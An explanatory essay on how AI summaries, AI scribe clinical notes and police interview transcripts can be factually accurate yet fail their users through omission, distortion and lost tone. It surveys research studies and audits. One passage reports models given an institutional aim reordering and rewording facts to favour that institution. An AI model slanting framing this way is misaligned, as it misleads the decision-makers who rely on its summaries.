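# When a factually correct AI output still fails its institutional purpose

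## How a true statement can fail the person who relies on it

Hospitals, police forces and other institutions increasingly use artificial intelligence to shorten long records. For example, software drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, or summarizes an asylum interview from its transcript. Someone then acts on the short version without ever seeing the source record, meaning the recording, transcript, file or set of documents the software worked from. People who test such software have mostly checked for hallucinations, which are statements that the source record does not support. But an output with no hallucinations can still lead its reader to the wrong decision.

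Suppose someone breaks into a shop one evening and police suspect a man named Cole. A neighbour gives them a statement containing ten facts. The prosecutor deciding whether to charge Cole will read only a six-fact summary, either A or B.

| Fact in the neighbour's statement | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| She lives opposite the shop | Yes | Yes |
| She heard glass break at 9.40 p.m. | Yes | Yes |
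| From her kitchen window she saw a man leave the shop | Yes | Yes |
| The man wore a grey jacket | Yes | Yes |
| The man carried a sports bag | No | No |
| The man walked towards the station | No | No |
| It had been raining | No | No |
| Cole owns a grey jacket | Yes | No |
| Cole had quarrelled with the shop's owner | Yes | Yes |
| Cole was in her kitchen from 9 to 10 p.m. | No | Yes |

Both summaries are entirely true to the statement, but a prosecutor who reads summary A learns of a suspect with a motive and the right jacket, while one who reads summary B learns of a witness who gives that suspect an alibi.

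The two summaries score the same on two standard measures. Precision is the share of statements in the output that the source record supports. Both summaries score six out of six, or 100%. Recall is the share of needed source facts that appear in the output. If all ten facts count as needed, both score six out of ten, or 60%.

The scores separate only when some facts count for more than others. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define an importance-weighted recall:

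weighted recall = (total weight of the facts covered) ÷ (total weight of all the facts on the list)

If the alibi has a weight of 5 and each of the other nine facts has a weight of 1, the total weight is 14. Summary A then scores 6/14, or 43%, and summary B scores 10/14, or 71%.

Someone has to choose those weights. Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for its salience to the topic, and combined the ratings. The alibi's weight of 5 in the example is arbitrary and may be too low. A summary with all nine minor facts and no alibi would score 9/14, or 64%, the same as a summary with the alibi and any four of the others. A prosecutor would not treat the two as equally good. A weighted average lets many minor facts make up for a missing major one, which makes it unsuitable for some decisions.

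### Omission, distortion and lost signals

The fault in summary A is an omission, meaning that it lacks information its user needed. Neither summary mentions the rain, but that is not an omission, because the prosecutor doesn't need to know about the rain to decide whether to charge Cole. The alibi is a material fact, meaning that it could change that decision.

A summary can also include every material fact and still mislead through distortion, which is a change of meaning, emphasis or implication that need not involve a false sentence. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested for this with 160 invented scenarios. In each, a language model received the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, with each of two instructions. One asked for a concise decision-support summary. The other gave the model an institutional role and an aim, such as raising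 enrolment.

Across 12 model configurations, the institution's aim hardly affected which facts the models included. The net tilt towards favourable facts never exceeded about one fact in every eleven scenarios. The aim had more effect on order and wording. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the models described the evidence in terms that suited the institution. Writing "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900, for example, keeps the figure correct but makes it sound small. A language model scored the wording from −1 (against the institution's aim) to +1 (in its favour), and the average shift was between 0.15 and 0.30, depending on the model tested. Six short facts fit easily into any summary, so the models were under little pressure to drop any, but a long case file would put them under a great deal.

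A summary can also lose attribution. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for a summary that presents what a speaker said as established fact. "Cole had quarrelled with the shop's owner" is an example if the only evidence is that the neighbour said so. Strictly, the source record does not support that sentence, but a checker who searches the statement for a quarrel will find one and pass the sentence. This error seems to be common. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories* (2026) compared models' summaries of real events with stories based on them, and found that lost attribution and dropped content were both more frequent in the summaries.

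A transcript can have every word correct and still leave out information the reader needs. If the neighbour paused for six seconds before saying that Cole was in her kitchen, the prosecutor would want to know, but the transcript may not show it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gives the example of someone who says that a friend's wife is probably deceiving her husband this evening. The speaker's tone can make it clear that he has no real evidence, but on paper the sentence reads as an accusation. Measuring recall will not reveal the omission if the tester lists the needed facts from a transcript that already lacks the pause or the tone. Someone has to go back to the recording to find it.

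### What readers take from silence

Every summary leaves things out, so neither comparing its length with the original's nor counting the missing facts can show that it omitted something important. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* that a financial document has no single correct summary, since different selections can all be fluent and plausible. They had a language model compress a section from each of 300 quarterly filings by large American companies to about 4% of its length. Other models then judged whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral, first from the full text and again from the summary. The judgment changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the same models reread the full text.

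Many of the facts the summaries left out were qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing qualifications back to the summaries that had changed the judgment, they restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. So missing context explains part of the damage, perhaps a large part, but far from all of it. The readers were also models, and human analysts might be more or less suspicious of a tidy summary.

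A statement can be accurate as far as it goes and still mislead because it omits a qualification the listener badly needs. The US Supreme Court called such statements half-truths in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) and used a 1931 New York case as an example. A seller of land had disclosed that two new streets might be built nearby, but not that another might cut the property in half. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that listing two streets amounted to a tacit statement that there were no others. In *Escobar* itself, the complaint alleged that a clinic had billed the government for therapy under codes for specific services without disclosing that many of its staff had no licence to provide them.

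The Court also noted that silence is ordinarily no basis for a claim of misrepresentation. A half-truth requires that someone has begun to speak. A summary always meets that condition because it offers an account of what the record contains, and a gap in it works much like the missing street. Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind, but that is irrelevant to a prosecutor whom summary A has misled. In *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, the philosopher Susan Haack (2011) separates two easily confused meanings of "partially true." The phrase can mean true in part, like a summary with one hallucination among five good sentences, or part of the truth, like summary A.

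In *Escobar*, the Court also set a demanding standard for materiality, under which minor breaches do not count. It regarded the government's paying a claim in full when it actually knows of a violation as very strong evidence that the violation was not material. The materiality of a fact to a summary can be tested in the same way, by giving the fact to the people who make the decision and seeing whether they decide differently.

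Grice's account of conversation explains why a reader fills the gap so readily. Grice held that people in conversation normally assume cooperation, and he set out maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purposes of the exchange require, and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming the speaker is following these maxims.

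His best-known illustration is a letter of reference. A teacher writes about a student who has applied for a philosophy post, but says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher knows the student well and knows that the reader wants more. The reader therefore infers that the teacher is holding back something he is reluctant to write, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

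That reader notices the gap because a reference for a philosophy post ought to mention philosophy. The prosecutor has no comparable reason to expect an alibi from a neighbour. The prosecutor also assumes cooperation, and so will assume that the summary would include anything in the statement that cleared Cole, and that it mentions the grey jacket for a reason. Grice wrote that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead, and that what someone says may be true while what they imply is false.

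Grice's own "dull" explanation for why people keep to the maxims was that they learn to in childhood and never lose the habit. Even if nobody should read software's output as if it came from a partner in conversation, an official who has spent years reading colleagues' summaries is likely to bring the same expectations to a machine's, especially when it arrives in the same place in the file.

### Adequate for what?

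Grice held that the right amount of information depends on the purposes of the exchange. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) makes a similar argument about scientific models. She says evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which is a different question from how accurately and completely it represents its target. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and their circumstances. A more realistic model is not always more adequate. A very accurate set of equations, for example, can fail as an explanation if it is too complex for its users to pick out what they need.

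Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the view from models to data, and it applies fairly easily to summaries. Summary A would serve a clerk who needs to know which witnesses live near the shop, but it fails a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone from the summary alone. The same summary would do much less harm in an office whose rules require the prosecutor to read the full statement before charging anyone. "Task fidelity" is a convenient name for the degree to which an output preserves what its user needs for the institution's task.

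Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. This weakness affects institutional records, which are often used by people who did not produce them. An officer's report goes to a supervisor, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and perhaps a jury, but the software's developer may have had only the officer in mind. Testing for factual accuracy instead would not help, since summary A is accurate for all of them. A tester can name the main uses and check each one, but nobody will foresee every later use.

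### Why testers look for falsehoods

To check an output for false statements, a tester splits it into single claims, looks each one up in the source record, and counts those the record supports. This method doesn't catch missing facts, because a missing fact "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). To find one, someone must go to the source, list what the output ought to contain, and search the output for each item.

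Research on omissions is scarce. In his February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!*, Ehud Reiter reported a quick search of papers from two leading language technology conferences. At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP 2025, the counts were 64 and 1. In a collection of papers in the field from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one, so the neglect appears to have grown.

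Reiter's numbers exaggerate the gap because a keyword search misses work that uses other terms. For example, Jafari and colleagues cite a paper from the findings volume of ACL 2025 that measures "coverage", which is much the same concern. But there is other evidence of the gap. Giannouris and colleagues compared eight existing evaluations of language models and judged that seven did not measure omission at all and the eighth did so only in part. Accountants, by contrast, define faithful representation as requiring completeness as well as freedom from error.

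Neglecting recall would matter little if models that scored well on precision also scored well on recall. Jafari and colleagues' results show that one score is a poor guide to the other. All six models they tested had higher precision than recall when writing biographies and when answering a varied set of prompts; GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 33.4% on precision and 7.2% on recall on the varied set. The paper concludes that models do substantially better on precision, but on a third set, of long factual answers, three of the six had higher recall. These were small or older models answering open questions with no source record to summarise, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would perform when given a case file.

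Reiter suggests that researchers have studied hallucinations more than omissions partly because hallucinations are easier to detect. The Pyramid technique, which dates from 2004, is an established way to check a text's content against a list, but making the list is hard. Reiter observes that most generated texts should leave out much of their input, so a tester must first work out which content the text needs to fulfil its purpose, and that takes knowledge of the field and of the user. Using an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's output, does not avoid the difficulty, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found such judges close to chance at noticing omissions in clinical notes. The *COVERAGE-TRACE* method alters one fact in the source and measures how far the change lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unaltered summary.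 A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. But someone must choose the fact first, and Karkehabadi and colleagues place that choice outside the method's scope. For the neighbour's statement, a person who knew what a charging decision depends on would have to put the alibi on the list.

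## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that transcribes a medical consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript. The draft usually follows the standard SOAP format, which has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the clinician's assessment, and the plan. Current products can produce a reasonable draft about a minute after a fifteen-minute visit, according to *AI Scribes* (2026), an editorial by Enrico Coiera and David Fraile-Navarro. The clinician then edits the draft and signs it.

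The next clinician to see the patient relies on the note for allergies, medicines, the working diagnosis and the plan. Payers and courts use it too. A commenter on Reiter's blog post pointed out that many health systems treat undocumented care as care not given, so an omission can cost a clinic its fee or make an honest bill look fraudulent. The commenter added that in many legal systems a gap in the note reverses the burden of proof in a malpractice case. A clinician wants the doctor's conclusions in medical language, while a court may care more about what the doctor and the patient said.

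The main safeguard is that a clinician reviews and signs the note. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary.

### The census of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) counts the errors in notes from three commercial scribes, labelled Scribes A, B and C. The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. They tested none of the company's products and released their prompts and verdicts, but a finding that scribes need careful checking suits its business.

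The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation it covered, which brought the total to 565 notes. No real patients took part, and the scribes had no patient records to draw on.

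Language models counted the errors in two stages. In the first, a model made twelve passes over every note. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. In the second stage, two models from different developers read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. About one in ten candidates survived, or 618. Some were the same error found by different passes, leaving an estimated 265 distinct errors.

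Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified failure. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two worked from audio. The invented names, sexes and dates might not occur in a clinic where the scribe can see the patient's record, and excluding them lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

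Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate failures without knowing which ones the models had verified. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also upheld all 13 rejected candidates mixed into the samples. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to confirm suspected errors they are asked to check.

### Notes that are false and notes that are unfit

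The failures fall into four classes from earlier research. The table's last column shows whether a note with a given failure could still be factually accurate, meaning every statement in it is true of the source record.

| Class of failure | Share of the 618 | Could the note be factually accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 33.5% | No |
| Addition | 29.3% | No |
| Omission | 23.1% | Yes |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 7.4% | Usually |
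| Unclassified | 6.6% | Unclear |

On this rough division, a check for false statements would have no reason to flag about three failures in ten.

The most striking false notes record physical examinations that never happened. Scribes B and C recorded such examinations for ten telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they could not examine the patient as they normally would at this point, yet Scribe C's note has a physical examination section describing the rash. A doctor reading the note later would think a colleague had seen it. The findings in such notes come from what the patient said but are attributed to an examination, an error that a checker can easily miss.

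Other errors are more obvious. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording missed the patient's answer about allergies, but Scribe B's note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Scribe A's note recorded the splint as applied.

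Other notes fail even though what they say is true. In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. Scribe A's note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the next clinician would have to guess the reason for the advice. There were 53 verified findings of this kind across 22 consultations, all from Scribe A and in both of its note formats, so the product's design is probably the cause. In a different case, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but Scribe B's note recorded a new prescription without the patient's allergy status.

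How much an omission matters can depend on who reads the note. One clinician advised a patient who worked as a nurse to stay off work, but Scribe A left the advice out of the plan. Whoever has to write the sick note needs it, though a doctor treating the patient for something else next year could do without it.

The boundary between the two groups is not always clear. A clinician named sudden weight gain as a warning sign that called for urgent contact, but Scribe A's note attached it to the instruction to book a routine appointment. Both details came from the consultation, but the note left out the urgency. Fox and colleagues count this as wrong output, though it could equally be called distortion. In another note, Scribe B left out the number of tablets when it shortened a dose of up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day to "500mg up to four times daily", which halved the maximum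 dose.

### Human reviewers found more omissions

When people rather than models look for the errors, omissions are usually the most common kind. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then looked for errors in the drafts. They found 127 errors in 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

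Fox and colleagues cite two similar results. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and found that 76.3% of the errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) put the share at 86.3%, but they had prompted ChatGPT-4 with transcripts, so their result is mainly of historical interest. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven scribes on eight recorded consultations and also found that most errors were omissions.

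A pilot at the University of California, Davis, is closer to ordinary practice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 notes that a scribe had drafted from their own visits in the summer of 2024. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Omissions made up 64 of the 142 reported problems, or 45%, compared with 54% to 86% in the other audits. One likely reason is that the survey form recorded whether a note had any omissions, so a note with five of them counted once.

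The largest of these studies is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), often called CREOLA after its annotation platform. All its authors worked at Tortus AI, which develops software for writing clinical notes. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from a set of 25 consultations, giving 450 pairs of transcripts and notes. Fifty doctors annotated the pairs, with two doctors assigned to each. They checked whether the transcript supported each sentence in the note, and whether each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript was represented in the note.

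Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. The notes wrongly omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%). Comparing these percentages understates how much more common omissions were, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The 450 notes averaged about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because people often take several sentences to convey one fact.

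Most of the other disagreements between the studies involve denominators too.

| Study | Origin of the notes | Omissions | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | 23.1% | Verified failures |
| Fox and colleagues | The same notes | 15.4% | Notes |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 83% and 54% | Errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five commercial scribes | 76.3% | Errors |
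| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 86.3% | Errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe in clinical use | 18% | Notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3.45% | Transcript sentences |

The share of notes with an omission was similar in the census (15.4%) and the Davis pilot (18%). The agreement may be partly coincidence. The Davis physicians probably missed some omissions, because they had no transcript to check against and typically rated a note about four hours after the visit.

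The doctors in the CREOLA study also graded each error. They called it major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, which is close to the test for a material fact. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations 286 to 84. In the Davis ratings, physicians also rated the risk as serious more often in notes with hallucinations (9 of 41) than in notes with omissions (7 of 64).

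Omission rates also depend heavily on how developers prompt the model. In one set of experiments, Asgari and colleagues cut the number of major omissions across 25 notes from 61 to none, with changes that included telling the model to record every important negative finding. They appear to have refined the prompts on the same consultations they used for testing, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. But the model made more major omissions when it had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, with 47 compared to 24 under a structured prompt without that step.

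The team also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. The census has no such comparison, so it can't show whether a scribe's note is worse than the one the doctor would have written.

### The reviewer's instructions change the count

An error rate depends on what the reviewer, whether a person or a model, counts as an error, and Fox and colleagues measured how much. They had the stricter of their two reviewing models rejudge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes under a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if the note was at all defensible or if there was doubt. The new one was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed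 the same.

The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, which raised the share of notes with at least one failure from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered, though less. The second reviewing model, working alone under the strict instruction, upheld 17.8% of the candidates and found failures in 54.8% of the notes. The same notes could therefore have produced a finding of "more than half" or "nearly all" instead of "one note in three", depending on the instruction and the model.

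Fox and colleagues decline to call either standard correct. One advantage of the strict standard for judging whether a note is fit for use is that it excludes anything clinically immaterial. But it also excludes every doubtful case, and this affects some kinds of error more than others. The models upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content and only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Upholding an omission means deciding that the note needed the missing fact, and a model instructed to refute candidates can nearly always argue that it didn't.

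In a model's review of 40 of the rejected omissions, ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician who went straight to the section where the fact belonged would still have missed it.

The review standard can explain only part of why omissions are 23.1% of the failures in the census but 54% to 86% of the errors in the audits by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg. The share of omissions was 28.2% under the lenient instruction, and would have been only 31.1% if the reviewer had upheld every candidate in the sample. Most of the gap must have arisen before the review, either in the search for candidates or from differences between the products and consultations. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for omissions, and a resident who has just read a consultation aloud may notice an omission that a model searching for wrong doses and invented names would miss.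 Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of the review but not of the search.

### Sound notes that fail a literal check

A strict reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and condemn a useful note. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Literal Summarization* how often this can happen. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has an interest in lower error rates.

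One study used a language model to write SOAP notes from 100 anonymized consultations and an LLM judge to look for hallucinations. When told to flag anything that nobody had directly stated in the consultation, the judge marked an average of 35.2% of a note's claims as hallucinated. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge was told to accept paraphrases, medical synonyms and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and was given entries from medical terminologies and drug lists to consult. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

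In one of the consultations, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals, and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining, and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never uses the word "ulcer" for what the patient might have. The literal judge marked the note's assessment, peptic ulcer disease, as a hallucination. It did the same with the drug name lisinopril, because the patient had called his blood pressure drug by its brand name, Zestril. It also flagged "nausea without emesis", although the patient had said that he felt sick but had not vomited.

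A note with all this removed would be less useful to the next doctor, the same defect as in the notes from Scribe A that left out the diagnosis. A developer who trained a scribe to satisfy the literal judge would teach it to write such notes.

Still, the tolerant judge accepted some things that a careful reader might not. The note's plan included considering a specialist referral if the symptoms persisted, which the doctor had not mentioned. The judge passed it as standard care. Another doctor would probably find the suggestion harmless, but a court trying to establish what this doctor had planned would find a decision that nobody had made. The note also stated the diagnosis as certain, when the doctor had only said that they needed to do some tests. It gave a smoking history of 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year), but the patient had said only that he smoked for about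 fifteen years, not how much.

The closeness of 9.1% to 10.4% supports the tolerant judge less than it seems to, because two reviewers can flag the same proportion of claims without flagging the same claims. The experiment also changed the judge's instructions and reference material together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It does establish that a hallucination rate for clinical notes means little unless the reader knows whether the judge allowed for inference. Precision has the same problem, because it depends on what counts as support. The doctor who held the consultation can settle most of these cases by reading the draft, because an inferred diagnosis appears in the text, where the doctor can accept or delete it.

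### From missing information to harm

Researchers have seldom measured how these errors affect patients. Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of AI summaries of clinical records and found only one that explicitly analysed the risk to patient safety. The most detailed evidence on harm from omissions comes from a related task, medical advice.

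*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked 31 language models what to do in 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had sought a specialist's advice. For each case, the study listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated whether each action would help or harm the patient, and how severe any harm would be. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action the patient needed.

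The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 50.2% of harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones. A typical severe omission was failing to order a critical test.

Much of the 76.6% share comes from the way the task is built, since omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even when Wu and colleagues had a program choose actions at random. In a later version of the paper, they also warn that their automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it, which is the same mistake the literal judge made. Even so, the models left out critical actions more often than expected by chance, and the better models did better mainly because they missed fewer tests and follow-up steps.

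Models that recommended more of the necessary actions also tended to recommend more actions of doubtful value. AI scribes have a similar trade-off, because a note that includes everything anyone might need makes the important facts hard to find. This is one reason for methods that rank clinical facts by importance, such as MED-OMIT.

The best models still scored higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians who worked without AI, and every model did potentially severe harm in fewer cases than a policy of offering only reassurance. In Wu's study, an omission is something specialists would have recommended and the model did not, whereas a scribe omits something already in the source record. The harm can be the same if the scribe leaves out a test that the doctor ordered aloud and nobody books it.

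With a scribe, the signing clinician has a chance to prevent that. Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors for the clinician to catch. A false statement is visible in the draft, but to notice an omission the clinician must remember what else came up, perhaps after seeing several more patients. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the drafts with available data unedited, and they changed 9% of the words in the median note. That doesn't prove they were careless, since many drafts needed little correction. General impressions of quality don't help much either. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), Ha and colleagues rated the notes from six scribes as good or excellent, although all six had deleted words or left things out. Nobody has yet tested how many of the failures in the census a signing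 clinician would catch, and Fox and colleagues call this the obvious next study. In a companion paper, they found that LLM judges also have trouble noticing what is missing.

### What the microphone misses

An AI scribe can accurately record everything said in a consultation and still omit information the clinician needs. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) describes a scribe that used video as well as audio to document simulated medication histories. It omitted only 10 of 2,160 items, and Fox and colleagues cite the study as showing that video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. Presumably the video captured medicine labels that nobody read aloud. The scribe still got 36 items wrong, including the names and strengths of drugs.

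AI scribes can copy an interpreter's errors into clinical notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which the interpreter made 20 scripted errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. When the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated the error in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10. In one exchange, the patient said they did not hear well, and the interpreter left this out.

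A note that repeats such an error still matches everything said in English. Neither a checker who compares it with an English transcript nor a doctor who speaks only English and remembers the visit perfectly will find anything wrong. Someone who understands the patient's language would have to listen to the recording to discover the omission.

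## Interview transcripts that lose pauses and tone

Police in England and Wales have to record almost every interview with a suspect, so anyone who doubts a transcript can check the recording, but few people do. According to *Tapes, transcripts and trials* (Haworth, 2018), the people involved in a case rely almost completely on the official transcript once it exists. Kate Haworth is a linguist at Aston University and a former barrister who has presented such transcripts in court.

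The recording requirement comes from the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Before then, officers wrote up interviews from memory, and in some notorious cases they invented what the suspect had said. Now a police administrative employee types a transcript from the recording. It is usually a summary with selected passages in full, since forces normally prepare a complete transcript only for the most serious cases. The Crown Prosecution Service uses the transcript when deciding whether to prosecute, and the defence gets a copy.

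If the case goes to trial, a police witness and the prosecutor read the transcript aloud, and the prosecutor generally reads the suspect's part. The jury therefore hears the suspect's words with the pauses and emphasis of someone trying to secure a conviction. At the murder trial of the doctor Harold Shipman, the police witness read out a detective's question about why Shipman had said "but". The witness left out that "but", and the prosecutor had to ask for the passage again.

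Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Under a 1994 law, jurors may draw inferences against defendants who rely in court on a fact they could reasonably have mentioned to the police but did not. The law also treats the transcript as a copy of the recording.

The typists Haworth interviewed at one police force had no training in how to transcribe speech. One ignored pauses, while another marked them with a row of dots. When a suspect did not answer, one would write "no audible reply", while another might write that the defendant "refuses to reply", which presents the silence as deliberate. Their guidance on what to include listed the points that the prosecution must prove for each offence, but not defences such as self-defence.

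One of Haworth's examples comes from an interview at a different force, with a man suspected of affray. An officer asked what he was going to do with a knife. He was silent for 2.7 seconds and then said, "sweet sod all actually". The official transcript records his answer word for word but omits the silence, and Haworth finds that he seems much more confrontational in the transcript than in the recording. Her students, given both versions, have repeatedly said the same.

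That transcript also covered only 7 minutes of a 15-minute interview. It left out the man's complaint that the officers had seen he was all right and left, then came back and arrested him. In its place, the typist wrote that the police had attended out of "concern for him", which nobody had said in that part of the interview.

*For the Record* (Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 recordings from one police force with their official transcripts. In the passages typed in full, the words were mostly right. But none of the transcripts showed emotion, including laughter and crying, and they left out pauses or marked them inconsistently. A row of dots could stand for a silence, an interruption, two people talking at once, or a switch from summary to full transcription. The typists told the researchers they left emotion out to be objective.

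### Readers were harsher than listeners

The Aston researchers also tested whether people judge a suspect differently when they read an interview instead of hearing it. In an earlier paper, Deamer, Richardson and colleagues (2022) used a three-minute clip from a real police interview with a woman suspected of involvement in a murder. The 60 participants were contacts of the research team and had no training in linguistics. Half listened to the clip and half read a transcript, as often as they liked.

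The readers rated the woman as significantly more anxious, nervous, agitated, aggressive and defensive than the listeners did, and as less relaxed, calm and cooperative. They were also more likely to think her account was untrue (p = 0.045; a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 22 if the format had no effect). The two groups did not differ significantly on whether she was credible, whether her story was plausible, or whether a court should find her guilty. The question about guilt is the closest to a jury's decision, but a sample of 60 people is too small to rule out a modest effect on it.

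Deamer and colleagues made 23 comparisons, and nine passed the usual test of significance, when about one would be expected to pass by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even allowing for the overlap between words such as "anxious" and "nervous", but it could explain the result on truthfulness.

The researchers had made the best transcript they thought ordinary readers could follow. It marked pauses, emphasis, overlapping speech and sniffs, so missing pauses cannot explain these results. The participants' comments suggest another explanation. Listeners described the woman's emotion as genuine in 22 remarks and as not genuine in 8, while readers described it as genuine in 2 and as not genuine in 12. Readers who see the word "sniff" know that she sniffed, but they have to imagine what it sounded like.

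In a follow-up, *Perceptual instability in police interview records* (2023), Tompkinson, Haworth and colleagues used the same interview with 250 people recruited online. Some heard the recording, and others read one of several transcripts that showed the pauses differently. Readers were again more likely than listeners to think the woman was lying, this time by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. They also found her less credible, plausible and sincere. How the transcript showed the pauses also affected people's judgments, and readers who saw pauses marked were much more likely than listeners to base their opinion on them.

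A more detailed transcript may therefore be more misleading. *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts* (Tompkinson and Haworth, 2024) tested this with 300 people and two clips from a mock interview, in which a real police officer questioned a man about an invented crime. For each clip, 150 people either heard the recording, read a plain transcript of the words, or read a detailed transcript that also marked pauses, emphasis, overlaps, whispering and laughter.

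| | Clip with short pauses | Clip with long pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 min 26 s | 1 min 59 s |
| Longest pauses by the interviewee | None over 2 s | 2.9, 5.8 and 7.9 s |
| Mentions of pauses by listeners | 7 | 34 |
| Mentions of pauses by readers of the detailed transcript | 39 | 37 |
| Transcript that gave impressions closer to the recording | Plain | Detailed, for most traits that differed |

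When the man's pauses were short, readers of the plain transcript formed much the same impression of him as listeners did on nine traits, including how nervous, credible and sincere he seemed. Readers of the detailed transcript took a worse view of him on all nine. When the pauses were long, the plain transcript made him seem more aggressive, agitated, defensive and angry than the recording did, and the added detail corrected this.

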